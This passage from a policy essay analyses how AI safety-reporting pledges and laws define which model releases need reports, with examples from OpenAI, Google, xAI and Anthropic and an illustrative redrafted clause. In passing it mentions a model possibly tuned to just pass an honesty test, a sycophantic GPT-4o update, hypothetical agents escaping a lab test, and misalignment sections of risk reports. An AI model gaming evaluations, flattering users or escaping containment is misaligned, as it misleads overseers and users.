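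If Congress overrides the state rules, the result depends on what replaces them. Anthropic has asked for a federal law that would require system cards at deployment and updates when a model is substantially modified. That would extend California's duty to the whole country, along with its least certain phrase, "substantially modified". A federal law that only blocked the state rules would leave American readers with just the voluntary pledges again.

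Neither American nor European law deals well with models that a company hasn't released. In California, large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are confidential, though an earlier draft of the law would have made such assessments public.

In the EU, a company can argue that the AI Act does not cover its unreleased models, because the Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. On this argument, if agents escaped from a laboratory test and attacked a real website, the attack would still count as pre-market research, however much damage it did.

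The Act's research exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The agents' attack on a working website fits that term poorly, because the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended the agents to escape. A better argument against the exclusion is that a company's duties for a model with systemic risk continue through the model's whole life, including its development. If the unreleased model is a later version of one already on sale, the company may already have to report on it to the AI Office. If it is an entirely new model that never goes on sale, the argument for the exclusion is much stronger.

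## How to write a scope clause that outsiders can check

A regulator can demand a company's records, but the outsiders who check a voluntary pledge see only what the company publishes. A good scope clause therefore uses conditions they can check with the launch announcement and a calendar.

### Listed cases or every release?

The White House text lists conditions and requires a report only when a release meets all of them. This saves work, because a company doesn't have to say anything about its many minor releases. But when no report appears, outsiders can't tell whether the company thought the pledge didn't cover the release, was running late with the report, or forgot.

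The alternative is to cover every public release unless the company publishes a reason for leaving one out. Some corporate governance codes use this approach, called "comply or explain". A company then breaks its pledge if it releases a model with neither a report nor a reason, and anyone can see that it has. Critics also have less to prove, because they only have to answer the company's stated reason instead of establishing four conditions themselves.

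A company could give a boilerplate reason for not publishing a report. OpenAI said it didn't publish a system card for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", but developers learned almost nothing from this about whether the model was safe to build on. An exemption is more useful if the company has to name an earlier report that still applies and explain why. For example, if OpenAI had pointed to the GPT-4.5 card, readers could have compared the two models' jailbreak scores when the Safety evaluations hub appeared a month later.

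The other drawback is volume, because a company that releases something every week would publish about 50 notes a year, and few people would read most of them. That is acceptable if a note is one paragraph long, but not if each one needs weeks of legal review.

### Measuring importance

Drafters have at least five ways to separate important releases from minor ones.

| Test | What an outsider can check | Main weakness |
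|---|---|---|
| Capability rank | Public benchmark scores | The answer depends on rivals' releases and on which benchmarks count |
| Gain over the previous model | The company's before-and-after scores | The company chooses the tests, and behavior can change without a gain |
| Training compute | Rough estimates | Small and distilled models can be dangerous too |
| Number of users | Whether free users get the model | Nobody knows the number on launch day |
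| New kinds of use | The launch post | A model can do the same things as before, but much better |

The number of users matters most for problems such as flattery or bias, where the harm depends on how many people talk to the model. New kinds of use are the easiest to check, because companies normally advertise it when they let a model operate a computer or make purchases.

A numerical limit is clear, but companies may aim for results just inside it. After xAI barred itself from deploying models that lied more than half the time on the MASK honesty test, it released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, according to Gallagher. The score alone doesn't show whether the rule worked and xAI made the model more honest, or whether xAI tuned the model to the test.

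The word that joins a clause's conditions can matter more than the conditions themselves. The White House text joins its four conditions with "and", so the critic who was 80% sure that each one held could be only 41% sure that all four did. If the clause used "or", the chance that at least one held would be 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%, but the clause would also cover many harmless releases.

Drafters can use a release's importance to decide how long its safety report must be, rather than whether the company must publish one. If a company then wrongly calls a release minor, readers lose some detail but still get a report.

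### The trigger and the deadline

General availability is the most convenient trigger for companies to publish a report, because the model has stopped changing and the report won't soon be out of date. But the company chooses that date. Google declared Gemini 2.5 Pro generally available 84 days after first releasing it to the public.

Outsiders can check the date of first public access, and the UK lawmakers asked Google to adopt it as the trigger. The clause still has to exempt small trials. Defining public access as "anyone can sign up or pay" works better than setting a limit on the number of testers, because only the company knows how many there are.

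Internal use comes earliest, but outsiders don't know when it starts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary safety policy, commits the company to publishing an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any model it has already publicly analysed. Outsiders can't see when Anthropic makes that determination, so they can't check whether it met the 30-day deadline.

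A same-day deadline is the simplest to check, but staff may rush the report because they are also busy with the launch. Anthropic (2026) describes a similar problem in the history of its policy. In 2024, it admitted finishing a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It said the extra days had produced better evaluations, and it extended the interval to six months. The exact deadline made the breach clear but didn't prevent Anthropic from relaxing the rule.

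A compromise is to require the company to publish whatever results it has on launch day and allow a fixed period, such as 30 days, for the rest. Users would then know at launch which tests the company hadn't finished.

### Short reports for small releases

A short report can still answer a specific question. In its online summary for Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic says in one sentence that it released the model with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Claude Opus 5. A reader who knows the Opus 5 safeguards can tell from this which protections against such misuse Sonnet 5.5 has.

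For a small release, a company could describe what it changed, give the results of any tests it repeated, and refer to an earlier report for everything else. But companies might call every release small, so the clause needs at least one trigger for a full report that doesn't depend on the company's judgement, such as a new model name.

Both kinds of report need a rule about missing results, because the White House text lets companies withhold some without saying so. Anthropic promises to disclose each redaction in its periodic reports and aims to give a brief reason. If the White House pledge had the same rule, outsiders could at least see how often companies withhold results.

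### Reporting by calendar

A company can also report at fixed intervals, regardless of what it has released. System cards are established, but other approaches seem "importantly better", as Greenblatt wrote in *Attaching requirements to model releases has…* (2025). A fixed schedule reduces the pressure around launches and can cover models that are never launched.

In February 2026, version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy introduced Risk Reports, which the company promises to publish every three to six months. Each report covers all models publicly available on a chosen date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models that Anthropic believes pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, either because they might act against human wishes in high-stakes settings or because they could automate research. Any internal model that does large-scale,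 fully autonomous research is included automatically.

Because the report covers every public model, nobody has to decide whether one is new, significant or at the frontier, which avoids nearly every dispute about scope for those models. Outsiders can check the interval between reports just as easily. Anthropic published its first Risk Report under the policy in February 2026 and the second on 14 August, within the six-month limit.

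The August report was 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). It contained facts that a launch-day card would probably not have included, such as the existence of "Model 2", which Anthropic does not plan to release. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5.

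Another was an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how the company ran 133 million chats with contractors without its filters against biological weapons from May 2025 to April 2026. The gap was an operational failure, so it didn't belong to any one release.

Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Risk Reports explain why Anthropic decided to go ahead despite the risks, which no other frontier company does in a structured way. They note that the system still relies largely on self-reporting. Anthropic must get an outside review only if a report covers a model above a very high capability threshold and has significant redactions, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for one.

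An outside review can also arrive late. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's assessment of one part of the August report, came out 67 days after the report itself. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. A review that arrives two months after launch is much less useful to people who already rely on the new model.

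The main drawback of reporting on a calendar schedule is that it separates a report from the decision to use a new model. Anthropic's August report covered the models available on 15 July, and its next one is due by mid-February 2027. A model released on 16 July could therefore be in use for about seven months before its first Risk Report. If Anthropic withdrew the model before the next coverage date, it would not have to report on it at all. thezvi writes that even the 30-day gap between coverage and publication now "seems like quite a while".

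Individual models also get less space. According to the contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the misalignment chapter has about one page on models other than Mythos 5 and Model 2. The reports focus on catastrophic risks, so a business that wants to know how often a cheap model gets facts wrong needs a different document.

Anthropic partly fills the gap with reports between the regular dates. It promises a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. But this promise again depends on the word "significantly" and on the company's own interpretation of it.

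On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, it had said that it didn't think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true. But Anthropic's promise of extra reports covers individual models it has already deployed, so it doesn't clearly apply to a finding about the company's overall progress.

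Anthropic still publishes system cards at launch, so its readers get both launch reports and scheduled ones. A company that published only scheduled reports would leave its customers less informed when they start using a new model.

### How detailed should a pledge be?

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, targeted and open to public verification. A precise commitment states its goal and what evidence would be enough to show the company has met it. For a reporting pledge, that evidence could be a public page with a date and certain headings.

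A targeted commitment applies to particular companies or to one layer of the supply chain. Some companies that signed the White House commitments mostly don't develop models, so it makes little sense to ask them for the same reports as OpenAI. A company that builds a product on another company's model could link to the developer's report and describe only what it changed.

To help outsiders verify pledges, Wang and colleagues suggest that each company publish what it did for each commitment six months after signing. They also want companies to make clear whether the pledge changed their behavior. Anthropic has a page about how it meets its voluntary commitments, but organizes it by "key areas of focus". A list organized by commitment would be easier to check.

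The usual objection to precise terms is that AI changes too fast. A 2023 pledge that named specific benchmarks would now require tests that almost every new model passes. Anthropic wants a legal minimum with "flexible, lightweight requirements" that can adapt as better practices emerge.

A strict promise can also distort what a company reports, or lead the company to withdraw the promise. Anthropic's earlier policy implied that it would pause development if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design that policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pause commitment.

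A new pledge should state its exceptions in the main text. Anthropic's old policy contained an escape clause, but Anthropic had put it in a footnote. When the policy changed, some people lost trust in the company because they had thought the promise was binding. Williams and Freund think it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to leave in place a promise it won't follow, but they worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

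This objection is serious for strict promises to stop work, but weaker for strict promises to publish, which burden a company far less. Companies might still refuse to sign a stricter reporting pledge, but a drafter can make that less likely by specifying when and where the report must be published while allowing some flexibility in which tests the company runs.

An outside body could keep the list of tests up to date. Gallagher compares this with American accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees that board. AI has no equivalent yet.

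### A redraft, as an illustration

The following version of the White House sentence is only an illustration. No company has signed it, and its numbers are placeholders.

> We will publish a safety note on every new or retrained model on the first day any member of the public can use it, whether it is free or paid and whatever we label it. The note will state what we changed and give our test results so far, or name an earlier report that still applies and explain why. Within 30 days we will add a full report with the four required contents if the model has a new name or scores at least ten percentage points higher than its predecessor on any test for dangerous capabilities.

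The table applies this text to GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental and the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT more sycophantic, all from 2025.

| Release | Note due | Full report due | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April | 14 May | Published some test results on 14 May |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental | 25 March | 24 April | Published a first card on 16 April and the last of the required contents on 17 June |
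| GPT-4o update | 24 April | None, unless a danger score rose by ten points | Did not announce the update in advance |

OpenAI would have missed both deadlines for GPT-4.1. The hub appeared on the thirtieth day but had only some of the required contents.

Because the redrafted clause applies "under any label", it would also have covered the two weeks when developers used GPT-4.1 under a code name. Both deadlines would actually have fallen about two weeks earlier, and the note would have revealed what OpenAI was testing. A drafter who wants to allow anonymous trials would need to add a time-limited exception.

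Calling Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental" would have made no difference. Google would have had to publish a note on launch day, but it published nothing for 22 days. Its longer card, with the results for severe risks, would have been four days late, and the technical report, with the results on bias and adversarial attacks, would have been 54 days late. Google would also have had to publish a note for the new version of 6 May, which its updated card covered three days later.

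The ten-point rule would need more work. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 4 of Google's 12 hardest hacking challenges. A successor that solved 5 would score 8 points higher and need only a note, while one that solved 6 would score 17 points higher and need a full report. One lucky attempt could therefore decide whether the company owes a full report. The rule also doesn't fit results that aren't percentages, such as a score of 1.27 times the human baseline.

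The clause would have required OpenAI to publish only a short note about the GPT-4o update, but OpenAI would have had to disclose in it that it was now training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. When OpenAI edited the system prompt three days later to limit the damage, it would not have needed to publish another note, because the clause covers only new or retrained models. Companies can therefore make urgent fixes quickly, but a company like xAI, which put many of Grok 4's safeguards in the system prompt, could also remove those safeguards without telling anyone.

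Users noticed the GPT-4o update within days because ChatGPT's personality had changed. With a subtler update, people outside the company might not know that a note was missing. A periodic report could list every update since the last report, so that outsiders could check whether each one had a note. They would still have to trust the company to make the list complete.
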